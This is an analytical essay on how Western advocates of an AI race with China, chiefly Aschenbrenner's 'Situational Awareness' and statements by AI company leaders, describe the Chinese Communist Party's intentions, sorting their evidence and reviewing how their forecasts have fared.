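# How Western advocates of an AI race describe the Chinese Communist Party's intentions

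## The texts, their authors and the kinds of evidence they use

Race advocacy is writing that urges the United States to develop artificial intelligence faster to stay ahead of China. Examples from June 2024 to April 2025 include essays by people in the AI industry, a newspaper advertisement, a company's proposals to the White House, and reports from a commission and a committee that serve Congress. Much of this writing describes either the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which rules China, or "Beijing", the usual shorthand for the party and state leadership together. Together, the texts portray a government that wants to dominate the world through AI, cares little about the technology's dangers and would cheat on any agreement to limit it. Few authors make all three charges, and how well they support them varies greatly.

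The prize in the race is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly every such task. Race advocates do not clearly separate the two. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) defines AGI as starting at human level and extending to systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. The commission's working paper *Two Loops* (March 2026) still uses that definition. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he writes instead of "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or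 weeks, and running in millions of copies at once.

A decisive advantage is a lead in AI large enough to let one state overpower all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 and defined it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that race advocates seldom use this phrase. Amodei, for instance, writes of "robust military superiority". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind the idea under the name "dominance doctrine". In this reasoning, AI systems become good enough to do AI research themselves, so even a small lead starts to widen on its own. The leader then uses those systems for weapons research and at some point can disarm its rivals quickly and with little harm to itself. This assumes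 that the leading state can keep control of its AI systems, which many researchers doubt.

### Why Beijing's intentions matter to the argument

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), two philosophers who oppose the race, identify four assumptions behind the case for it in *Against racing to AGI*. These are that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever alone controls it gains a decisive advantage, that national security depends heavily on who that is, and that some rival is already racing or probably will. The last two are at least partly claims about China's government. Losing is less frightening if China's leaders would do nothing terrible with a decisive advantage, and there is much less reason to hurry if they are not trying to build AGI quickly.

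Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the race advocate's view as a simple game between two states. Each state gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the other side does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the case for racing in it doesn't depend on predicting Beijing's next move. But scoring the state left behind at 0 depends on a judgement about Beijing's intentions, because it assumes that living under a Chinese lead would be worse than a race between both states, with all its dangers.

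The value of 4 for racing alone is also open to dispute. Suppose a rushed project is so likely to go wrong that racing alone is worth only 2. Racing then yields 2 whatever Beijing does, while holding back yields 3 if Beijing also holds back and 0 if it doesn't. Restraint is the better choice only if the chance that Beijing holds back is greater than two in three. (The figure is illustrative; Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to take only the order of the outcomes seriously.) Two readers who agree about everything else, including how dangerous AI is, can therefore disagree about whether to race or negotiate because they estimate this chance differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the chance isn't fixed, because what Washington does affects whether Beijing races.

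### The texts in order of date

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea, traces American worry about losing an AI race to China back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In a 2023 essay against AI safety regulation, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that China sees AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control, full stop".

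The main texts followed within a year of one another:

- **June 2024.** Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", a long essay in chapters. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose job, as Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a set of lecture slides, puts it, was to make AI much smarter than people follow human intent. In the chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner asks the United States to lock down its AI laboratories against theft and to keep a lead of around two years.
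- **July 2024.** Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, called in the Washington Post for a "U.S.-led global coalition" on AI. Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) lists his four requests: better security, far more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new institutions for global governance.
- **October 2024.** Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, mostly about the good that AI could do, includes an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries.
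- **November 2024.** The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that reports to Congress every year, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported.
- **January 2025.** Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full page of the Washington Post to tell President Trump that "America must win the AI war". Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, describes the five-point plan behind the advertisement, in which Wang wanted the government to invest more in AI and change what it spends the money on.
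- **January 2025.** Amodei returned to the subject after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the American frontier. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, asks for strict enforcement of the limits on selling advanced chips to China.
- **March 2025.** OpenAI (2025) sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. By Transformer's account the company invoked competition with China in every one of them, including faster building of data centres and looser copyright limits on training data.
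- **April 2025.** The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on DeepSeek, in which it recommended wider chip export controls and better enforcement of them.

The executive branch was using similar language by then. Trump's Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global dominance" in AI, and the administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan that July. Anthropic has since published two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies hold a commanding lead and another in which China is competitive near the frontier.

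These authors favour different policies. The USCC wants a large public programme, OpenAI mostly asks the government to help private companies build, and Amodei's second essay is more about slowing China down than speeding America up. Some also address safety. Aschenbrenner wants a long lead partly so that the United States can give up some of it, for example by pausing for six months at a dangerous moment. Altman proposed a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or on ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses. Wang, in the letter behind his advertisement, asked for federal standards for testing AI systems. In July 2026 Amodei called for mandatory safety testing together with tighter chip controls, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) records. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expect to offer China a bargain eventually, and want to do so from a position of clear superiority.

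### Three claims about Beijing

Under the varied recommendations lie three claims about what Beijing intends:

1. Beijing seeks dominance through AI.
2. Beijing does not care about AI safety.
3. Beijing would not keep an agreement to limit AI.

Advocates of a race use three claims about Beijing's intentions to support different parts of their argument. If Beijing seeks dominance, losing the race is a disaster. If it doesn't care about safety, nobody can expect it to slow down out of prudence, so American caution would give China the lead. If it would break its word, a treaty would put the side that honours it at a disadvantage.

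The claims are also independent of each other, so evidence for one is rarely evidence for another, even when an author combines them. A government could want to dominate the world and also be terrified of losing control of its own AI systems. It could regulate AI carefully at home and cheat abroad, or be naturally reckless and still keep a treaty because inspectors were watching.

The first claim is also ambiguous, because "dominance" may mean selling the most AI systems, having the best ones, or being able to overpower every other state. Most large countries would like the first two, but coming second threatens a country's survival only if dominance has the third meaning.

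### Intention, capability and incentive

An intention is what a state means to do, a capability is what it is able to do, and an incentive is what it would gain by doing it. Suppose a neighbour has a spare key to a house and knows there is jewellery inside. The neighbour has the capability and an incentive to steal it, but most neighbours with keys do not intend to steal.

Aschenbrenner is more careful about the Chinese Communist Party's intentions than many of his readers have been. He argues at length that China could catch up, and that any state would be tempted to leave an arms agreement secretly or suddenly to gain a lead before others can respond (known as "breakout"). But he also writes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP."

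The difference matters most for the third claim. A writer who says that Beijing would break an AI treaty may mean that this regime is dishonest, or that the temptation would be too strong for any government. The second argument applies equally to Washington, so it is not evidence of anything distinctive about the CCP. The two explanations also call for different remedies. Better inspection and slower-moving technology would weaken the temptation to cheat, but a regime determined to deceive would still look for ways to do so.

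### Five kinds of support

Authors who make claims about intention can support them in five ways. The invented examples below concern an imaginary rival state.

*Stated policy* is evidence from a government's plans, laws and speeches. An argument from it might run, "The rival's ten-year plan sets a goal of world leadership in AI, so the rival means to lead." It shows what the leaders want their officials to work towards, and often where the money will go. It cannot show how seriously they take the goal (governments announce a great many) or what they want the lead for. For example, Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms* that Altman cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. A fair test is to read one's own government's papers in the same way. People in Washington don't usually take an American order that uses the phrase "global dominance" as proof of a plan to subjugate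 other countries, and a Chinese plan with milder wording can't prove more.

*AI conduct* means what a government does about AI: spending, regulation, diplomacy. An example of an argument from conduct is "The rival has moved half of its advanced chips into one state laboratory, so it is trying to build AGI." Conduct is generally better evidence than words because it takes resources that a state would be unlikely to commit just to sound ambitious. But one act can serve several purposes. A giant data centre, for example, can train a weapon or run a shopping site. The most revealing conduct may also be secret, so a lack of visible effort doesn't show that a government is making no effort.

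The *general record* is a regime's behaviour in matters other than AI, such as repression at home or broken treaties. For example, someone might argue that a rival that jails journalists and tore up a fishing agreement would also abuse AI and tear up an AI agreement. Such a record is good evidence of what the leaders are willing to do to people in their power, and a reason to trust their promises less. It is much weaker evidence of their plans for AI. A regime risks little by breaking a fishing agreement, but breaking an AI agreement might cause the accident it was meant to prevent, and a ruthless government can fear that as much as a decent one. The record also needs to include the agreements the regime kept.

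*Inference from capability* is the reasoning that a state will do something because it could. An example is "The rival builds power stations faster than anyone, so it will build the largest AI cluster." The premise may be sound, and a defence planner has to take it seriously, but by itself it is almost worthless as evidence of intention, because states don't do most of what they could. Japan, for example, has long had the plutonium and the engineers for a nuclear weapon and has not built one. Capability is still relevant, because a rival's intention would hardly matter if it couldn't act on it.

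A *bare assertion* is a claim about intention for which the author gives no source or argument, such as "The rival will stop at nothing to win." It shows what the author believes, or wants readers to believe. It can still have some value as evidence, because an author with long experience of a government, or with access to intelligence, may know more than a short text can cite. But readers can't check it, and someone who knows nothing about the country could write the same sentence. OpenAI told the White House in its submission that the CCP was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The date can be traced to the State Council's 2017 plan, but the claim that the CCP is determined is harder to source.

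## How "Situational Awareness" describes the Chinese Communist Party

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case for an AGI race with China without claiming to know what Beijing wants. His background is in AI, not the study of China. He graduated from Columbia University at nineteen and later worked at OpenAI, which fired him in April 2024, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Two months later, he published "Situational Awareness" and launched an investment fund. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might build and guard superintelligence, says his essay brought Silicon Valley's talk of a new Manhattan Project into the mainstream.

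### The argument step by step

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage, and he uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched them in numbers, though an attacker normally wants three to five times as many soldiers as the defender. According to "Situational Awareness", the ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the outcome to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, stealth and sensors.

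Aschenbrenner then supposes that billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A one-year lead would then equal more than ten years of ordinary progress, and a lead of two or three years would create a gap as wide as the one between the US-led coalition and Iraq in the Gulf War. He thinks such a gap would be decisive even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, and swarms of tiny drones could disable them.

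The comparison with the Gulf War works better for conventional war than for nuclear war. The 100-hour ground campaign followed more than five weeks of bombing, and Iraq, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons with which to threaten retaliation. Aschenbrenner's claims about disarming a nuclear power are guesswork about machines that don't exist. Axios wrote in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) that he relies on "lots of speculation and projection".

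Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on China being able to compete, and he thought many people were complacent about this because American export controls had cut China off from the best chips. He expected China to outbuild the United States and steal its algorithms. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's version was only two to three times worse for the money. The handicap would be smaller for a whole data centre because, on his figures, manufacturing accounts for less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia processor, and processors for 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre. Tripling the manufacturing cost would therefore add less than a quarter to the total, if the seller's profit stayed the same.

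Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit the size of AI computing clusters more than chips would. The largest cluster he imagined would need 100 gigawatts, and in the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

Aschenbrenner saw algorithms as the American strength. He thought they accounted for at least half of progress in AI, and that the secrets of American laboratories might soon be as useful as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But in his view the laboratories guarded those secrets about as well as an ordinary startup would. He rejected the objection that Chinese laboratories would lack the hands-on skill to use stolen secrets, because they were already training large models and someone could explain the missing recipe in a one-hour call. His worst case was the theft of a finished model able to do AI research by itself,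 which would wipe out the American lead at once.

"Situational Awareness" warns that a Chinese victory could lead to a dictatorship that never ends. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a coup. Robot forces obedient to one leader would remove that check, and AI could assess every citizen for dissent. The essay argues that because nobody knows for certain which values are right, societies need to be able to correct their mistakes, and a permanent dictatorship would take that ability away. This argument doesn't depend on American values being superior. The essay also says that anyone would find it hard to resist using this kind of AI power, and it warns elsewhere that the head of an American AI company could use it to overthrow the US government.

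"Situational Awareness" calls for a two-year American lead because a two-month lead would be too short for anyone to stop and make the systems safe. It considers a treaty too unstable to rely on while the race is close. Once an American victory was certain, it would have the United States offer China non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits, in return for accepting rules on safety and the spread of weapons. That offer could appeal to a government that mainly wants to survive and be left alone, but it would have little appeal for one set on world conquest. The last step of the argument therefore assumes a more ordinary Chinese government than the earlier warnings suggest.

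### How he handles intention

His admission that he does not know the CCP's intentions leads straight into a list of things the party has done or says it wants. The list has nine items:

- the party's continued reverence for Mao Zedong, with estimates of 40 to 80 million victims
- the detention of a million Uyghurs
- the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms
- mass surveillance, by phone tracking and by neighbours who report on one another
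- the censorship of text messages
- police pressure on the families of students who protest abroad
- Xi Jinping's rule for life
- the aim of taking Taiwan by force and "reeducating" its people
- the pursuit of a "China-centric world order"

Aschenbrenner concedes that the party might behave responsibly abroad even if it had superintelligence. But he writes that the history of such dictators "is not pretty", and that if America loses the race "we risk it all".

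Read carefully, the argument in *Situational Awareness* is about risk. A reader can accept it without thinking that Chinese conquest is likely, as long as conquest seems likely enough to guard against. But Aschenbrenner sometimes writes as if he were certain what Xi would do, as in a sentence that *Panda vs. Eagle*, a critical reply, highlights: "The torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first."

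Seven of the nine items concern how the party treats its own people, including those in Hong Kong and abroad. They are good reasons to dread living under its rule, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it wants to rule anyone else. Only the other two, on Taiwan and the world order, bear on that. *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that Aschenbrenner may simply have taken the CCP for another Soviet Union. The writer's impression is that Beijing cares about national security, the Chinese people and Chinese territory, and that beyond places like Taiwan it seeks domination only as far as it needs to feel safe. The writer claims no expertise, so this is one outsider's impression against another's. Still, the party's aims abroad are the right thing to argue about, and more examples of repression inside China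 would not settle that argument.

Aschenbrenner predicted that Beijing would race for AGI, but by his own account it was not yet doing so in June 2024. He writes about what to expect "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", and in the companion chapter *Lock Down the Labs* he says that the party "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning that it wasn't yet convinced AGI was coming. He thought it would start racing because the events that he expected to alarm Washington (software that writes itself, companies worth ten trillion dollars) would alarm Beijing too. That reasoning doesn't depend on communism or on Xi, and it would apply to any large country with a rival. When he tells readers to "operate under the assumption" of an all-out Chinese effort, he is giving advice about planning, not reporting a decision that Beijing had made.

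"Situational Awareness" is just as tentative about safety, and never states as fact that Beijing is careless about AI. It says Chinese developers could get ahead "if they're willing to apply less caution", that the party "may well" skip precautions a responsible American project would take, and that China "might not have the same caution". It is more definite about the United States, saying the country would "almost certainly" race with "no holds barred" if its lead were only two months. In its account, a close race makes both sides reckless, whatever their form of government.

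### What his sources support

The table sorts his main claims by the support he gives for them. For two of them, he relies on the Party's incentives, which are as weak a guide to its intentions as its capabilities are.

| Claim | How firmly he puts it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| China could compete for AGI | "a pretty clear path" | Capability, with sources on chips and costs |
| Beijing will make an all-out effort to build AGI | An assumption for planning | Incentive: Beijing will see what Washington sees |
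| Beijing will get hold of American AI secrets | A flat forecast | Conduct: an arrest over code from Google, and an FBI statement on Chinese hacking |
| Beijing would use superintelligence to dominate others | A risk | General record, plus stated aims on Taiwan and world order |
| Beijing would be less careful than Washington | "If", "may well", "might" | Bare assertion, offered as a possibility |
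| An agreement to limit AI would collapse | "extremely unstable" | Incentive, for any state |

The links in this chapter of "Situational Awareness" follow the same pattern. The pages on chips cite trade analysts, Reuters and Bloomberg. The list of the regime's record is also well sourced, with links to the BBC, Amnesty International, the New York Times and China's own state news agency, among others. For the "China-centric world order", the chapter links to March 2020 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which predates ChatGPT by more than two years.

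Only two links bear on what Chinese officials think about AI, and neither supports the idea that they seek dominance through it. One, in a footnote, is to a South China Morning Post story, cited for the claim that worry about relying on American open-source models had reached China's premier, which is a worry about being behind. The other is to a draft AI law, which Aschenbrenner cites when he says the party might decide AI threatens it and "impose stifling regulation".

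The one link on Chinese AI policy in "Situational Awareness" leads to a draft law written by legal academics, not the government. A university institute posted the draft on WeChat in March 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation that year as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, subtitled "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars". In that translation, Article 3 would oblige developers to prevent and control ethical risks, which is weak evidence that Beijing might be cautious. "Situational Awareness" dismisses that possibility with "I wouldn't count on it" and gives no source.

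### Three replies

The political commentator Richard Hanania grants much of Aschenbrenner's case, including AGI by about 2027 for the sake of argument, and he also wants better security at the laboratories. But he doubts that Beijing would recognize the importance of AGI on its own. He thinks officials often copy what their counterparts in other countries are doing instead of working out what would make their own country powerful.

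Hanania's main example is biotechnology. China is stricter than the United States about genetically enhancing children, though some Americans have long warned that it would breed enhanced children and take over the world. When the scientist He Jiankui produced the first gene-edited baby, Western ethicists protested and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Hanania infers that China would treat AI as a weapon mainly if Washington did so first. He worries that American policymakers will believe "Situational Awareness" and that Beijing will then follow them, not that Xi will read it. Hanania reports that Aschenbrenner acknowledged the trade-off in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and hoped that more Americans than Chinese would read him.

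I think Beijing would have recognized AI's importance even if others had kept silent about it, because it already had plenty of cues. Its own AI plan dates from 2017, and Washington restricted sales of advanced chips in October 2022. AI is also much more tempting to a government than enhanced babies are, because it earns money and helps officials within a year or two, while enhanced babies would take decades to be of any use to the state.

 

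American talk of a race may still make an all-out Chinese effort more likely. Hanania also cites something the Chinese government did, while Aschenbrenner cites no comparable action to support his prediction that it will mobilise.

Unlike *Situational Awareness*, *Panda vs. Eagle*, from autumn 2024, argues against an AI race. Its author works for the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The paper accepts that superintelligence might give a decisive advantage, but argues that if China and Russia believe the United States is about to gain one, they have every reason to attack first. It also argues that there is little point in winning a race to build something nobody can control. It adds that people worried about AI seemed to be winning the argument in Beijing, but names two senior figures there who resist any restraint.

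Aschenbrenner calls the incentives for a first strike "tremendous" and expects states to consider disabling each other's AI clusters. His offer to China is meant to prevent such attacks. He could also point out that American restraint gives no protection against an uncontrollable system built in China, so cooperation has to bind both sides. But he would make his offer only when it is clear that the United States will win, which is when Beijing would have the most to gain from an attack. Beijing would also have to trust an American promise of non-interference when it could no longer punish a breach.

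In *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) disputed the timetable for AI and hardly discussed Beijing's aims. He argued that language models could not reason, that good training data might run out, and that nobody knew how to stop models from making things up. He also warned against "false existential stakes", arguing that leaders who think the next three years will decide everything can justify almost anything, as American leaders did when fear of communism led them into Vietnam.

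Progress in AI has weakened Kannegieter's claim about reasoning. In August 2024 he could point to GPT-4's failures at five-digit arithmetic, but AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Aschenbrenner's defenders can fairly say that he judged the speed of progress better. They can also say that a threat may be real even when governments overreact to it, as the Soviet arsenal was. Kannegieter's warning about stakes still holds, because leaders in a hurry have less time to find out what Beijing is doing.

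### How his forecasts about China have fared

Aschenbrenner was right that China could compete. In June 2024 he noted that a Chinese company had matched GPT-4 only after more than a year. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (June 2026), written with a good deal of help from AI, puts the best open Chinese models three to six months behind the leading proprietary ones. Aschenbrenner had also predicted that open models would fade and that secret algorithms would give America a lasting lead, which the scorecard marks as plainly wrong.

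Aschenbrenner saw "a very reasonable chance" that China would make 7-nanometre chips on a large scale within a few years. The evidence is mixed. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has reached a third generation of that technology, but TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, an industry newsletter, calls it silly to portray Chinese advances that are years behind as shockingly close to Western ones. Chinese companies also still want American chips.

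Aschenbrenner's firmest forecast was about theft. "In the next 12-24 months", he wrote, "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP". That period ended in June 2026, and the public evidence doesn't show whether he was right. *America's Superintelligence Project* describes every leading American laboratory as "almost certainly" penetrated by the CCP. The best-documented case, which Aschenbrenner cited, is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026. But Ding took Google's files in 2022 and 2023, before the forecast, and his conviction doesn't show that the laboratories lost later breakthroughs.

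China's progress doesn't prove theft either. The scorecard credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with real innovations in model design. It also treats as credible the allegations that Chinese companies trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, which doesn't require a spy inside a laboratory. A successful theft might stay secret for years, so the forecast is hard to refute or confirm.

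Aschenbrenner's forecast of a state mobilisation matters most for Beijing's intentions. He thought it likely that by about 2026 or 2027 the CCP would have launched "a formidable AGI effort". No such crash programme was publicly known by late 2026, though there is still time, and a government might hide one. Some of what Beijing has done fits the forecast poorly. After President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, the Financial Times reported that Chinese buyers would have to explain to regulators why domestic chips wouldn't do. A government racing to build AGI would probably take every good chip it could get, although one preparing for a long contest might prefer to build up its own industry. Chinese companies also give away the weights of their best models, which would be strange if Beijing already regarded those models as decisive weapons.

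Washington hasn't acted as Aschenbrenner predicted either. He expected a security clampdown, but Dubach's review *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, updated in August 2026, found commercial deals and looser export controls instead. Dubach rates Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy well above those about political coalitions, where decisions are less predictable.

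## How AI company leaders describe Beijing, and what they stand to gain

People who run or fund AI companies have written about Beijing more briefly than Aschenbrenner, usually in a few sentences before making a request. They also give less evidence, and their requests often match what their companies sell or need.

### What the texts claim

An early example is Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay against AI safety regulation. He wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that "China wins global dominance and we — the United States and the West — do not", a sentence Transformer quotes. He claimed that Beijing openly wants to use AI to control its population and to spread that model abroad through its telecoms networks and foreign loans, but he quotes no Chinese document. Chinese companies do sell surveillance equipment abroad, which supports part of his claim, but selling cameras to a government falls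 far short of dominating it. He wanted American companies to build AI as fast as they could, with few rules.

A year later Altman wrote in the Washington Post that there were two possible futures and "no third option". In one, the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI; in the other, states or movements "that don't share our values use AI to cement and expand their power".

Altman's evidence about China is its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. He also quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will "become the ruler of the world", which is not evidence about China. Putin said this to Russian students in 2017, and in the same talk he promised that Russia would share its knowledge if it led.

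In a passage reprinted by the technology news site OODA Loop (2024), Altman then predicted that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would hoard its benefits, force foreign companies to share user data, and build new tools for spying and cyberattacks. He gave no source for any of this. The prediction about data is the easiest to believe, because a 2017 Chinese law already requires organisations to help the state's intelligence services. The prediction about hoarding looks less plausible now that Chinese companies give away the weights of leading models while OpenAI sells access to its best ones.

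Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* discusses autocracies in general. He worries that AI will make propaganda and surveillance more effective, and sees no reason to expect the technology to favour democracy by itself. He therefore proposes an "entente" of democracies, an idea he credits to a draft from the RAND Corporation, which would gain a lead in AI and use it to build superior armed forces and share AI's benefits with a growing circle of countries that support it. Transformer describes this as a bargain in which authoritarian countries convert to liberal democracy, but in the essay the last holdouts would only have to stop competing with the democracies.

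Amodei named China in his essay on DeepSeek three months later. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips. If China could get that many, he wrote, both countries would have such systems and the world would be "bipolar". Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a while, and they might turn that lead into a lasting one.

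Amodei doubted that a bipolar world would stay balanced, because China could put more of its talent and money into military uses. With its large industrial base, it might then take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". He inferred this from China's capabilities. He hoped the United States and its allies would take almost exactly the same lead, so his case depends on the difference between the two governments. He described no particular incident, and covered that difference in one sentence near the end, where he wrote that Beijing has violated human rights, has behaved aggressively abroad, and would be "far more unfettered in these actions" if it matched America in AI.

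Amodei wanted Washington to enforce its chip controls strictly and extend them to the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that China could still buy. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth roughly $1 billion, but he did not think this showed that the controls had failed. He argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion. In a footnote, he said he wanted to deny China military dominance, but not the benefits of AI in science and medicine. Chip controls restrict both, since the same chips can train a model for either purpose.

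Alexandr Wang called the AI contest a war in a January 2025 advertisement, but the reported arguments from the letter behind it are about capability. According to Transformer, he warned that China was progressing rapidly and that America risked falling behind. He had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Even if that is right, it does not show what China intends, because a country can spend heavily out of fear or to improve its factories.

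OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House is the most insistent of the texts. It mentions China more than 30 times and says that Trump's policies can ensure that American-led AI prevails over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". The company asked the federal government to shield AI developers from differing state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal agencies. It also asked for assurance that training on copyrighted works counts as fair use, which would have helped it in court, where the New York Times and several authors were suing it over such training.

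OpenAI justified both requests by arguing that China would gain if American companies had to obey rules that Chinese ones could ignore. The same argument would apply to a friendly country with lax rules. The claim that the CCP is "determined to overtake us" makes the requests sound more urgent but doesn't strengthen the argument.

| Text | Claim about Beijing's intentions | Support | Policy request |
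|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, June 2023 | Wants AI for population control and will export that model | Bare assertion | Build fast, with few rules |
| Altman, July 2024 | Would use a lead to spy, take data and entrench its power | Stated policy (the 2030 goal), then bare assertion | Security, data centres, export rules, global institutions |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Autocracies in general would use AI for repression | Inference from what AI makes possible | A coalition of democracies that leads, then shares |
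| Amodei, January 2025 | Would act more aggressively if it matched America in AI | General record and inference from capability | Strict, wider chip controls |
| Wang, January 2025 | Little beyond the word "war" | Capability | More federal investment, spent differently |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Determined to overtake America by 2030 | Stated policy for the date, otherwise bare assertion | Relief from state laws, fair use for training, data centres |

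### Fear of autocracy and claims of a plan

Andreessen and OpenAI assert that Beijing has a plan to win the AI race. Amodei mostly argues that any autocracy with very powerful AI would be dangerous, whether or not it had such a plan. Altman makes both arguments to some extent.

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, gives the clearest version of the second view. He singles out the CCP because China combines strong AI companies with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state, and he says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. He also lists democratic governments and AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power. Jack Clark (2025), another of Anthropic's founders, made a similar argument to a House committee, calling AI systems "a reflection of the societies that build them" and arguing that the personal preferences of people in an authoritarian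 country would make no difference.

The two views need different evidence. Someone who says that Beijing is racing to dominate the world through AI ought to be able to point to a programme, a budget or an order, and could turn out to be wrong. Amodei fears what the party would do with a lead that it might gain by accident, so he would still have reason to worry if China were proved to have no AGI programme. The party's record at home is relevant evidence for that fear. But his argument can't show that China is trying to get such a lead, so it is little help in judging how fast the United States needs to move.

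A fear of autocracy should also apply to autocracies friendly to the United States. In 2025 OpenAI announced a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic took investment from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Neither emirate is likely to overpower the United States, and both companies can reasonably say that China's size makes it a special case. But that answer implies that they fear China's strength at least as much as its form of government.

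Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", and points out that he is handing powerful systems to an American military with its own record of aggression. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy is against American security interests whatever one thinks of China's government. Neither objection shows that Amodei is wrong about the CCP, but both show how much his case depends on the coalition behaving better than the alternative and keeping better control of its machines.

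### Who gains from the story of a race

"When the Chips Are Down", a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, makes the charge of self-interest most fully. It traces how the technology industry used the story of a race with China to promote an agenda that included export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu's article in Transformer, which draws on the paper, describes many of the cases.

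In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square while he was trying to win over the Chinese government. Two years later, answering senators after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, he warned that restricting American work on technologies like facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

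Companies that sell to the armed forces used the argument to ask for bigger military budgets. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Palantir has won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Wang's Scale AI received one worth $249 million in 2022. Other companies cited competition with China to oppose regulation. In 2024 Andreessen's firm paid for a website with a warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might help China gain superiority in AI.

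*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often appealed to rivalry between countries. The chief executive of DeepMedia, for example, warned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". This warning is hard to reconcile with the claim that American companies need freedom from rules because their Chinese competitors have none.

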